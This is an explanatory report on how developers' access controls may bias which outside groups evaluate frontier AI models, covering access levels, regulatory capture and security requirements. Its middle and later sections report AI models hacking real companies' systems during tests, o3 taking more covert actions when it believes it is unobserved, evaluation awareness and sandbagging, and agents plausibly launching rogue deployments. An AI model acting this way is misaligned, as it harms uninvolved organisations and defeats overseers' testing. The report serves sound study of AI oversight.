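# Do access controls bias who gets to evaluate frontier AI systems?

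## Who tests frontier AI systems from outside, and what access do they need?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, build these models and generally keep their best ones on their own servers. Everyone else uses the models through a chat window or a programming interface (API) that the developer controls. A third-party evaluator is a person or organisation, separate from the developer, that tests a model or checks the developer's safety practices. Evaluators often need things only the developer can provide, such as early access to an unreleased model, a version without its safety filters, or internal documents. Access controls are the rules on who may test a model, how deeply, for how long and with what right to publish. Developers write most of these rules, and governments have begun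 to write some. If the rules favour certain kinds of evaluator, they may also affect what the public learns about the models.

### Why outsiders test at all

Developers test their own models before anyone else does. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes a typical evaluation, in which researchers give the system a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, such as find a flaw in software or help with a dangerous biology protocol, and others test for bad behaviour such as lying. A developer that finds a dangerous skill can postpone the release or train the model to refuse certain requests.

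Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give two reasons for not leaving safety testing to the developer. First, a company cannot foresee every risk of its own product, and a close-knit team tends to talk itself out of its doubts. Second, the people who judge whether a model is safe enough work for a company with a financial interest in releasing it, and safety teams come under pressure to narrow their tests or sign off early. There is some evidence that outsiders help. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by the British and American government institutes, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. Staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which all do this kind of testing, helped write the paper. They have an interest in there being more of it, but the problems that developers fixed were still real.

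Once a model is on sale, anyone with an account can test it, but only in the form that customers get. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) points out that a commercial product's safety filters can hide what the underlying model can do, and that query limits may leave an evaluator with too few results for sound statistics. Any harm may also have already begun by the time a released model is tested. Testing before release avoids these problems if the developer agrees to it.

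Some evaluators now think outside testing starts too late and should begin while a model is still in training. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued afterwards that a badly behaved model will do harm during training or internal testing, well before any customer sees it (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026).

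An evaluator can also examine the company instead of the model. METR reported in March 2026 that a staff member had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a larger review, in which its staff used the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, along with non-public information about how the companies used them. They concluded that agents working inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without any human knowing. Nobody could have assessed this from a public chatbot, because the finding concerns models and uses that the public never sees.

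### The evaluators

Small research groups, most of them nonprofits, do much of the best-known outside testing. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after leaving OpenAI, and it became known for measuring the length of tasks that AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research specialises in deception by AI models, and SecureBio specialises in what models know about biology. Transluce, a nonprofit, studies the behaviour of AI systems, and its head of governance chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, the field's industry group.

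Some outside evaluators are companies. Irregular tests models' hacking skills, and Goodfire studies their internal workings. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, is due to place staff inside Anthropic as embedded evaluators, with access close to an employee's. More conventional contractors also evaluate AI systems for clients, including the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen (Curi, 2026, *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*).

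The most important outside testers are two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both test models before release. Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the two bodies several versions of their safety classifiers, the filters that screen a model's inputs and outputs, along with details of the filters' design and known weaknesses. Few other outside testers are known to have received such deep access.

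The last group is academics and independent researchers, such as Stephen Casper at MIT, a co-author of the Charnock paper, and Anka Reuel at Stanford, who studies how well evaluations work. Brundage and colleagues say that most outside assessment relies on public information and publicly available products. Researchers who want to look inside a model can use open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. They often develop techniques there that evaluators would like to use on closed models.

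Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field of outside testing consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. METR is much smaller than the AI developers, which employ thousands of people. It had 20 employees not long after it became independent in December 2023, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. It still has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

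Outside evaluators have started to raise money quickly. CNBC reported that in August 2026 METR announced around $71 million in commitments, raised over six months, and compared this with the $13.6 million in total contributions on METR's tax filing for 2024. The comparison overstates the growth a little, because donors may pay out a commitment over several years. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) announced about $17 million from a single funding initiative, more than METR recorded from all donors for that whole year, which suggests that some of the money was to be paid later. Funding is still clearly growing, and not only at METR. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists a $22.7 million general-support donation in October 2026 to Epoch, a research nonprofit that builds difficult tests for AI models. Vals AI, a for-profit company that measures how well models do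 industry-specific tasks, announced a $40 million funding round in August and has grown this year from eight employees to about 30, CNBC reported.

Hiring may now limit METR more than money does. Barnes has said that METR struggles to hire enough researchers despite the funds it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers, but it does use what it calls "significant free tokens", which give it free use of the companies' models. Evaluators without such an arrangement have to pay for every query.

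### Three levels of access

Evaluators long lacked common terms for the access developers gave them, which made external evaluations hard to compare. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels, each specifying how much of the model the evaluator can access, how much the developer discloses about it, and how much time the evaluator gets.

At Access Level 1, the evaluator has black-box access, meaning they can send the model inputs and read its outputs. They can also do more than a customer can, including reading the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), trying versions saved at different points in training, switching off the safety filters, and using a "helpful-only" version that was never trained to refuse harmful requests. The developer also provides basic information, such as the model's standing instructions and the topics left out of its training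 data. This access lets the evaluator distinguish inability from refusal. If the public version declines to explain how to culture a pathogen, it may lack the knowledge or be withholding it. The helpful-only version wasn't trained to withhold it, so its answer is much better evidence of what the model knows.

Access Level 2 is grey-box access, which gives the evaluator some view of the model's internals and some power to alter it. The evaluator can fine-tune the model (train it further on data of the evaluator's choosing), change how it picks its words, and see log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next word or word fragment. Log-probabilities help with rare events. If a model gives one particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries, an evaluator who samples 1,000 answers has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9999^1,000 ≈ 0.905).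 With log-probabilities, the evaluator can feed in that answer and add up the values for its successive words to calculate how likely the model was to produce it. This works for a given wording, but a behaviour that can take a thousand different wordings is harder to measure. Fine-tuning can expose hidden skills. If a little extra training brings out a dangerous skill, the model probably already had it beneath the safety training, and a thief or a determined customer might bring it out too.

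Access Level 3 is white-box access. The evaluator can see and change the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it processes an input) and the gradients, which show how a small change in one part of the model would alter the result. The developer also provides full internal test reports and a detailed account of the training data. This access lets an evaluator look for things that don't appear in the output, such as signs of sandbagging, where a model underperforms on purpose. A probe, which is a simple statistical test trained on activations, may detect these signs even when the model's written answers look like real inability.

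Each higher level of access exposes more of the developer's secrets and increases the harm a careless or hostile evaluator could do. Charnock and colleagues nonetheless consider the second level "clearly within reach" for developers today, with existing technical and legal safeguards. As of January 2026, they knew of no outside evaluator who had piloted the third level, white-box access, on a closed model, but they worked from public information and may have missed private arrangements.

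Common practice often falls short of even the lowest level because testers get too little time. All three levels assume at least 20 business days, which the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI treats as adequate for most evaluations. Outside testers of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a week or less. SecureBio agreed on five business days with OpenAI's Astra model in 2026, narrowed its assessment to fit, and received four, as NPR found in its published disclosure. In a few days, an evaluator can run existing tests but usually doesn't have time to design one for a new model or repeat a run that went wrong.

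### The case for looking inside

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits, and Charnock and colleagues build much of their scheme on that work. A language model has far more possible inputs than anyone could test, so an evaluator who can only send prompts sees a tiny sample, and the result depends heavily on which prompts they thought to try. This is a serious weakness when looking for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because even ten thousand harmless answers are very little evidence about an untested input. An evaluator with white-box access can also use gradients to guide the search towards inputs that cause trouble, or alter the model's activations directly and observe the effect.

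Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (May 2026) adds the problem of evaluation awareness to the case for deeper access. Recent models can often tell a test from real use, and some behave better when they think they are being tested. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3. When they removed the passages in which o3 speculated that it was being evaluated, its rate of covert actions (roughly, secretly withholding or distorting information) rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. A black-box evaluator could not have run this experiment, because it requires rewriting the model's reasoning partway through.

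Reading a model's chain of thought reveals evaluation awareness, the model's awareness that it is being tested, only when the model writes it down. Apollo cites Anthropic's analysis of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which found evaluation awareness in the written reasoning at a rate of 0.8% and in the activations alone at 6.5%. An outside evaluator who could read all the reasoning but not the activations would therefore have missed most of the evaluation awareness Anthropic found.

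Apollo's conclusion that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and always affects the result goes beyond the evidence. The o3 experiment covers one model, and most of the Mythos runs showed no detectable awareness. Apollo also earns its income from tests of this kind, so it would benefit from deeper access. Shallower tests still have some value. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that there is now "pretty strong evidence" that current models don't game their tasks in pursuit of some long-term goal. But it seems well supported that, for deception in particular, good behaviour in a black-box test is weak evidence, and that it gets weaker as models get better at spotting tests.

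Information from the developer can fill part of the gap. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5 before its release in 2025, it gave the company a checklist of questions, and the answers made it more confident that its measurements weren't misleading, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2025). But this meant METR relied partly on OpenAI's word, which outside testing is supposed to make unnecessary.

The developer controls both routes. A researcher needs little more than an account to test a public chatbot, but needs an invitation to test the same model before release. The developer has to set up a helpful-only version or a fine-tuning interface and trust the person using it. Access to activations requires still more, perhaps a special interface or a desk in the developer's offices. NPR found no law that requires a developer to provide any of this. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told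 Axios that companies give access to their private models voluntarily, so "you have to stay on their good side." Evaluators whose tests need deeper access have more to lose if the developer changes its mind.

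## What would it mean for access controls to bias the evaluator pool?

A developer that decides whether outsiders can test its models also decides which outsiders. According to Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, frontier companies largely control what gets assessed, who conducts the tests, who pays and what the public sees. It would be surprising if companies with that much control never picked evaluators who suited them. But the charge that access controls bias the evaluator pool contains four separate claims:

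1. Access controls shrink the evaluator pool, meaning all the outside evaluators who can in practice test a given model at a given depth.
2. They shrink it unevenly, so that some kinds of evaluator lose more than others.
3. The uneven pool reports different findings from those a more even pool would report.
4. The difference serves whoever set the controls.

Each claim could be true while the next is false, so each needs its own evidence.

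### Evidence for each claim

Counting the evaluators who get access doesn't show that access controls shrank the pool, because there may have been few capable evaluators to begin with. According to a commentary in Fortune (2026), most expertise in frontier AI safety is inside the companies that build the models, and Kalkar and colleagues also describe qualified evaluators as scarce. To show that the pool shrank, someone would have to count the groups that could run a given test and wanted to, then see how many the developer turned away. Even a full record of refusals would leave out groups that never applied because they expected to be refused.

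A small evaluator pool can still be unbiased. If a developer with room for three evaluators drew them by lot from everyone qualified, the draw wouldn't favour anyone. Admitting some kinds of evaluator at lower rates than others that are equally able and equally careful with secrets would be evidence of bias. But equal ability is hard to establish, and unless it is established, a low admission rate for university labs, for example, may only mean that fewer of them met a sensible standard.

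A skewed pool may also produce the same findings as a balanced one, if everyone runs much the same tests. Comparing published reports won't settle this, since favoured evaluators may get deeper access and more time, and would find more for that reason alone. An experiment could instead give several kinds of group the same model, the same access and the same number of days. Kalkar and colleagues recommend something similar for certifying individual evaluators: proficiency tests like those in forensic laboratories, with some hidden in routine work so that evaluators can't tell simulated cases from real ones. Someone studying the evaluator pool could plant known flaws in a model, then record which flaws each group found and which it reported.

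If different evaluators report different things, the difference could hurt the developer as easily as help it. Showing bias therefore requires establishing which findings go missing and whether they would have harmed the developer, for example by delaying a release or prompting a lawsuit. The bias doesn't have to be planned. A company could choose evaluators purely on their technical record and still end up with a group that overlooks the company's most embarrassing problem.

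### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical example, 40 groups are competent to test a model. Ten are established, meaning they have worked with developers before, and 30 are not. The developer's screen passes 80% of the established groups and 20% of the others, leaving eight established groups and six others. The established share rises from 25% (10 of 40) to 57% (8 of 14). A stricter screen that passed 20% of both kinds would leave only eight groups, two established and six not, and the established share would still be 25%.

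Now suppose the developer admits three groups to test a model with two flaws. Flaw X is the kind that established groups specialise in finding, such as a dangerous biology skill. Flaw Y is the kind they seldom look for, such as bad medical advice in a language none of them speaks. An established group finds X with probability 0.5 and Y with probability 0.05. An outside group finds X with probability 0.2 and Y with probability 0.25.

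If the groups' results are independent, meaning that one group's missing a flaw doesn't change the chance that another misses it, we can multiply the chances of a miss. Three established groups all miss X with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, so at least one finds it 87.5% of the time. All three miss Y with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.857, so at least one finds it only 14.3% of the time. The table also shows the case where the established groups share all their blind spots, so each finds exactly what the others find.

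| Three groups admitted | Chance of finding X | Chance of finding Y |
|---|---|---|
| Three established, independent | 87.5% | 14.3% |
| Two established and one outsider, independent | 80% | 32.3% |
| Three established, sharing all blind spots | 50% | 5% |
| Two established sharing all blind spots, plus one independent outsider | 60% | 28.8% |

If the groups' mistakes are independent, replacing one of the three established groups with an outsider lowers the chance of finding X by 7.5 percentage points and raises the chance of finding Y by 18. If X could help someone start an epidemic and Y is a minor nuisance, the developer should keep all three. But if the established groups share all their blind spots, the second and third add nothing, and the swap improves the chances of finding both flaws. Real groups presumably fall between these extremes, so the value of the swap depends heavily on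 how much their mistakes overlap. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* argues in more practical terms that outside evaluators are valuable partly because their varied expertise better matches the range of real uses.

The example assumes that outsiders are better at finding Y. If they had the same detection rates as established groups, and their mistakes overlapped no less, the 57% share would make no difference to the findings. The tilt helps the developer if Y would embarrass it, but hurts the developer if X would delay the launch, because the groups it picked are the most likely to find X.

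### Three routes to capture

When an overseer comes to serve the people it oversees, this is usually called capture. *Corporations and Regulators* (2013) uses "regulatory capture" for cases where a corporation's influence on its regulators causes its interests to prevail over the public's. Outside evaluators aren't regulators and can't block a release, but the public relies on their judgement in a similar way. A developer could capture them in at least three ways: by selecting them, by making them depend on it, or by sharing their outlook.

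Selection can bias the results even if every evaluator is honest. Some evaluators are stricter than others, so a developer that keeps inviting back the ones whose last report it liked will end up with a lenient set, even if no one alters a report. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if the first didn't give them a top rating.

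Whittaker (2021) argues in *The Steep Cost of Capture* that technology firms choose their critics in a similar way. In a passage that Casilli, a professor at Telecom Paris, shared on a mailing list, she accuses the firms of "funding and elevating their weakest critics". She adds that when firms treat discrimination by software as a bug for engineers to fix, they shut out scholars who have no computer science training. She was writing about AI ethics, so this isn't evidence about who tests frontier models today, but a technical entry requirement could exclude the same scholars. Companies also have reasons to want honest research. Brookings' *6 principles for independent research in a digital world* notes that a firm's interests sometimes match a researcher's, for instance when the firm would learn something it couldn't find out alone, but that firms often restrict access to their data for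 strategic reasons.

Dependence, Whittaker's main subject, affects evaluators after they get access. She argues that the celebrated advances in AI came mostly from huge concentrations of data and computing power, which a few companies own. Researchers who want to work on modern AI therefore need those companies, which gain influence over what universities study and what the public learns. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the PAAI framework, which sorts evaluation projects by who controls the resources. The paper interprets Whittaker as saying that researchers who depend on a company's infrastructure feel an implicit pressure to avoid findings that might lose them future access, even if nobody censors them.

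In a later social media thread, Whittaker wrote that academics must either pay full price, which none can afford, for access to the big companies' resources or get it cheaply by tying themselves to one of the companies. This applies more to training a model than to testing one, which usually costs far less. But evaluators can't buy deeper access, which only the developer can grant, so an evaluator who falls out with the developer can't get it elsewhere.

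There is some direct evidence of this pressure. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* describes how METR and Redwood Research wrote up their investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. They changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after feedback from OpenAI, which also redacted nonpublic information. They stood by their findings and said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

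An evaluator with little to lose itself can still soften a report, because developers might abandon outside investigation altogether if it hurt them too much. METR and Redwood both described this worry. METR has no funding from AI companies to protect, and Buck, who works at Redwood, wrote in *Notes on axes of variation in third party risk assessment* that losing Redwood's official ties to developers would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat".

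Evaluators may also come to see things the way developers do. The legal scholar James Kwak called this "cultural capture" in his work on bank regulators, including *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis* (2013). According to ProMarket's summary, he found that regulators tend to adopt the views of people they see as part of their own group, people they regard as having higher status, and people they know socially. Kwak argued that before the financial crisis, the industry won regulators over partly by persuading them that deregulation was good for the public.

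Cultural capture is very hard to prove. Kwak (2013), in *Tobin Project Book on Regulatory Capture*, wrote that it can produce the same outcomes as ordinary capture without any corruption, but that it is hard to distinguish from plain ideology. Kwak (2016), in *Cultural Capture in Black and White*, fully conceded the problem, because any regulatory decision has more than enough possible causes and data on who mixes with whom are hard to find. The same difficulty arises with AI evaluators, among whom Kalkar and colleagues fear an ideological "monoculture". If evaluators and developers both worry more about bioweapons than about biased hiring software, they may have absorbed the view from each other, or they may have looked at the same evidence and reached the right conclusion.

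Each of these problems calls for a different remedy. Letting in more outsiders would help if the developer had been picking lenient evaluators. It would do little about dependence, because the newcomers could lose their access too. If the problem is a shared outlook, newcomers would help only if they think differently from the current evaluators.

### Developers' favourites and governments' favourites

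Governments can also bias the pool, and they may favour different people than developers do. A developer might prefer an evaluator that is quick, discreet and familiar with its products, while a government might prefer its own institute, a contractor with security clearances, or a group whose politics it likes. A company might be willing to work with a foreign academic whom a security agency would bar, and the agency might want to examine closely a military risk that the company would rather play down. As a historical parallel, Whittaker argues that the US military shaped academic research during the Cold War and punished people who dissented.

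Two opposite biases can hide each other. In the invented example, the developer's screen left eight established groups and six outsiders. Suppose a government then requires security clearance, and only one of the established groups and three of the outsiders can get it. Established groups again make up 25% of the pool, as they did before the developer's screen. Someone who checked only that figure would miss that two rounds of selection had cut the pool from 40 groups to four, all of them acceptable to both the company and the state.

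Political favouritism may also be harder to police. Kalkar and colleagues say that disclosure and recusal can manage financial conflicts of interest, but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain. For example, an evaluator can declare its shares in OpenAI, but it is less clear what it should declare about its sympathy with the government.

### The case for a selective pool

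The example assumed that all 40 groups were competent, which a defender of vetting could dispute. Suppose instead that only eight of the established groups and six of the others can do the work. A screen that admits exactly those 14 makes no mistakes, yet the established share still rises from 25% to 57%. So an uneven pool doesn't prove that the screen is unfair. Established groups are also plausibly better on average, since they have had more practice and have already shown that they can keep a secret.

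Vetting is meant to select for competence and trustworthiness. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for frontier developers, says its members want outside assessments that are "rigorous, secure, and fit-for-purpose". Developers have an obvious interest in saying this, but Kalkar and colleagues, who are critical of developers' control, also want evaluators to pass checks on their expertise and security, and to lose their status if they mishandle confidential information. They object to developers choosing the evaluators and want an independent body to do it.

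Adding evaluators can also make the evidence worse. The example counted only the real flaws that groups found, but weak evaluators also report flaws that don't exist. If each of ten weak groups has a 10% chance of raising a false alarm, and their errors are independent, there is a 65% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65). Someone has to investigate each false alarm, and after a few, people may stop listening to outside evaluators, including the good ones. A weak group that finds nothing can also do harm if the public takes its report to mean the system is safe.

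Close ties with the developer may also be unavoidable. CFA Institute's *Corrupt or Collaborative*, a report on financial regulators, says that regulators have to deal with firms constantly because firms know more about their own business. The report adds that it is difficult to judge objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting. Baxter's *Understanding Regulatory Capture* lists the revolving door, the movement of people between a regulator and the industry it oversees, among the common charges of capture. But in a field where most of the expertise is inside the companies, hiring their former staff is also an obvious way to get good evaluators. *Making Sense of the AI Auditing Ecosystem* (Bogen, 2025) describes the general problem as a trade of access for credibility.

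Keeping evaluators at a distance can also make their work less credible. Buck gives the example of AI Lab Watch, a public scorecard of AI developers. It at first rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it, and some people at Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, then said they found the scorecard less credible. A developer can make outsiders look unreliable by telling them too little, and then cite that unreliability as a reason to keep them out.

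These are good reasons not to treat an uneven pool as proof of bias, but they justify a particular screen only if it measures competence. A history of working with developers is a convenient proxy for competence, but a new group can't build that history without access. A screen based on it will therefore miss newcomers as they improve, even if it is accurate at first. Picking the best individual groups also doesn't always produce the best team. In the invented example, a developer that ranks groups by how often they find X will choose three established ones every time, and those three will miss Y about six times in seven.

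## Why do developers restrict access, and who can meet their security requirements?

Developers screen evaluators for security as well as competence. An evaluator with deep access could steal a model, leak it by accident, or lose a password to someone who wants to steal the model. Developers also have trade secrets to protect. Outsiders can rarely tell whether a developer refused access for security or commercial reasons, since a leak that helps a criminal may also help a competitor. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) attributes the closed release of frontier models to a mixture of commercial concerns and growing concern about misuse. Some evaluators can meet the resulting security requirements much more easily than others.

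### The security case

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) set out the security case in detail in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*. They wrote it for a taskforce convened by the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025, and 39 experts contributed, including AI engineers, evaluators, security specialists, policy researchers and staff of frontier developers. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an obvious interest in how the report ranks the dangers. But the report states that its views aren't necessarily Google's, argues against blanket restrictions, and accepts that strict access rules have limited where and how independent researchers can run meaningful tests.

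Their main product is a matrix that rates eight types of access for eight kinds of security risk, including theft of the model, tampering, accidental leaks and stolen passwords. A high rating means the access is a primary way to carry out the attack, which would be much harder without it. Medium means the access makes the attack meaningfully easier, and low means it helps only indirectly. The table shows how many of each rating each type of access received.

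| Type of access | High | Medium | Low | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Reading its internals | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Changing its internals ("write access") | 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Settings and standing instructions | 0 | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Training data | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Evaluation data and results | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Tools and network connections | 1 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
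| Computing infrastructure | 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 |

Write access ranks as the riskiest kind of access because it lets someone tamper with the model itself. They could remove its safety training or plant a backdoor, and Hurel and colleagues point out that every later user would then get the altered version. By contrast, someone who tricks a chatbot into ignoring its rules affects only their own session.

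That last step depends on how the developer arranges the test. If the evaluator works on a separate copy of the model that the developer later deletes, the changes never reach a customer. The remaining danger is that the evaluator, or someone with the evaluator's password, misuses the altered copy while it exists. The matrix also gives a single set of ratings to fine-tuning and direct editing of the weights (the model's trained parameters). Charnock and colleagues think developers can provide fine-tuning access today, but a developer who took the matrix literally might refuse it.

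The authors based the ratings on published research, reported incidents and the taskforce's views, and call them "merely indicative rather than conclusive". The ratings also don't always match the text. The authors say querying and evaluation data are the types of access with the lowest overall risk, but each has one high rating, while settings and standing instructions have none.

Most of the real cases in the report don't involve evaluators. One concerns DeepSeek, a Chinese company that OpenAI suspects of copying its models through mass querying, and another concerns a former Google employee charged with stealing trade secrets. The closest case is LLaMA, a language model that Meta distributed to approved outside researchers in February 2023. The full model, including its weights, ended up on a public file-sharing network. The leak is a good reason not to hand out weights but a weaker reason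 to keep out small teams, since Meta had approved the recipients and an evaluator can do a lot without a copy of the model.

### What the controls demand

Hurel and colleagues also list controls that would reduce the risks. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls and share responsibility for nearly all the others between developer and evaluator, leaving none to the evaluator alone. They don't compare evaluators by size or estimate what any control would cost, but it is fairly clear what most of the controls would involve for two academics and for a large firm.

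Personnel screening is quicker for two people than for fifty, but a failed screening affects a small team more. A firm can assign another employee, while a two-person academic team loses half its members. University groups are also often international, and Brundage and colleagues note that export controls may restrict whether foreign nationals can see certain information. A doctoral student who is an excellent evaluator could therefore be excluded because of their nationality.

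The security assessment before access is probably the hardest requirement for a small team. A large firm can show the assessor written policies, managed laptops, a plan for handling breaches and perhaps an existing certificate. Two academics use their university's network and can't rewrite its policies for a developer. They might pass if the assessor looked only at their two project laptops, but fail if the assessor looked at the whole institution.

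Hardware security keys, small devices that a user plugs in or taps to log in, are an easy requirement to meet. They are cheap, and two people need only a few. A firm has to issue and track many more, but it may well do so already.

Logging places little burden on either kind of evaluator if the developer records the sessions on its own systems. But a developer who reviews every query can see which tests the evaluator runs, and could train the next model to pass them. This would most hurt a small team that has spent a year writing a single set of test questions. Brundage and colleagues instead want the testing environment to stop the developer from observing or influencing the tests. As a compromise, a third party could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected breach.

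In a no-export environment, evaluators can work with sensitive material but can't copy it out. The developer builds the environment, so academics don't have to pay to run secure servers. A large firm may find it less convenient, because it can't take the model to the tools it has already built. Both would need the developer's permission to take results out, and the developer could withhold it to block an unwelcome finding.

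Contract terms may matter more than equipment. Hurel and colleagues list "IP [intellectual property] non-compete clauses" but don't give their terms. A firm has lawyers to negotiate such clauses and enough staff to keep work for different developers separate. An academic whose next job may be with a rival developer is less able to agree to them, and a university may refuse to sign. A requirement to destroy data afterwards is easy to meet but conflicts with academic practice, because nobody can check a result without the records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to keep enough documentation for someone else to reproduce their work. This conflict would be less of a problem for a firm that writes private reports for a client.

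Liability may also deter evaluators. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors, who have far less money than developers, may face liability out of proportion to their fees and refuse to audit the riskiest systems. A large firm can spread that risk over many contracts, while a team of two academics depends on whether their university will cover them.

Brundage and colleagues estimate, "with very high uncertainty", that a basic audit lasting from several weeks to a few months could cost $300,000 to $600,000. They suggest $1 million or more for a deeper audit, and several million dollars a year for one with continuous access. These figures cover whole audits, with no separate estimates for security, insurance or computing.

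Much of the cost of security is fixed, so even an impartial assessment favours large evaluators. Suppose, for illustration, that passing one costs $50,000 a year. This adds 17% to the costs of a team that does one $300,000 audit a year, but less than 2% to those of a firm that does ten. The small team has to charge more, find a donor or drop out. Academics who test models for free have only the last two options. A uniform security rule can therefore exclude more small evaluators than large ones, even if no developer intends it.

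### The Irregular accidents

In 2026, a series of accidents at Irregular, the company that tests models' hacking skills, cast doubt on whether established evaluators are safe. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model tries to break into a mock system and retrieve hidden information. According to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026), Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. The models' instructions described a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error gave them internet access, and they treated the real systems as part of the exercise. They mostly used basic techniques, such as trying weak passwords. A few days later, OpenAI reported a similar case in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website.

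Meta then said on 5 August that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability in another company's system, and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular (Gold, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). Gold also cites a report by The Information that the model had made changes to the affected company's internal system.

The break-ins in Google's case happened in May but became public only in September. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* describes how the model guessed a password at a company that shared its name with the fictional target. In other runs, it searched the web for the name, found login details belonging to other companies, and used them. Irregular told Google about this in late July, according to The Tribune's *Google’s Gemini breaks out of test environment to hack three external firms*. Google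 told only the affected companies and the authorities until the Wall Street Journal asked. It argued that the model had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

Irregular said it had fixed all known problems on its side, and that the Meta case involved no sophisticated hacking or escape from a sealed environment. It also promised a paper on how to run such tests securely. Google also worked with Irregular to change the testing process, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*.

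The models entered the systems of companies that had not agreed to take part in any test, so developers are right to demand care from evaluators. But screening evaluators by reputation would not have excluded Irregular, because four leading developers already used it. These incidents don't show that a newcomer would have done better. Irregular presumably runs far more hacking tests than any university team, so it has more chances to get one wrong. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs to find its cases.

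The accidents also give a security reason to avoid relying on a small pool of evaluators. Irregular described Meta's case as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed. The error affected both developers because they shared a contractor. If they had used different evaluators, it would probably have affected only one of them.

The RUSI matrix gives little warning of this kind of accident because it concentrates on harm to the model and its owner. It defines exposure as the leak of sensitive information about the model, and it marks accidental exposure as not applicable to tool access and network connections. Checking what the model could reach on the internet before each run would have been a more useful precaution here. Two careful academics could do that as well as a large firm, though it may be harder than it sounds because, a source told Gold, some tests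 deliberately allow limited internet access to mimic real attacks.

### Making security less dependent on size

If developers supplied more of the security themselves, the evaluator's own laptops and policies would matter less. Bucknall and Trager proposed doing this through a research interface, a version of the ordinary programming interface with extra functions for researchers. The model's weights stay on the developer's servers, and the researcher sends requests and receives results.

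Bucknall and Trager reviewed published papers and interviewed people in the field to find out which functions researchers needed. Many evaluations at the time required only querying the model, preferably after some fine-tuning, but research into how models work often required viewing and changing their internals. The core functions they recommended included fine-tuning, the probabilities behind each word, versions that stay available after an update, and families of related models. Beyond this core, their catalogue of possible access includes running a researcher's own calculations on the model's internals through an interface. The developer could do this on its own servers and send back only the results.

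This arrangement would prevent a leak like LLaMA's, but Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) note in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that people can use even a basic interface to extract training data or copy a model's abilities. Developers would therefore want to limit queries and choose their users. Bucknall and Trager themselves reserve the extra functions for "sufficiently trusted researchers, working on sufficiently relevant projects". A team without a track record could fail that test, although a developer takes a smaller risk on a newcomer when it can cut off access at any moment.

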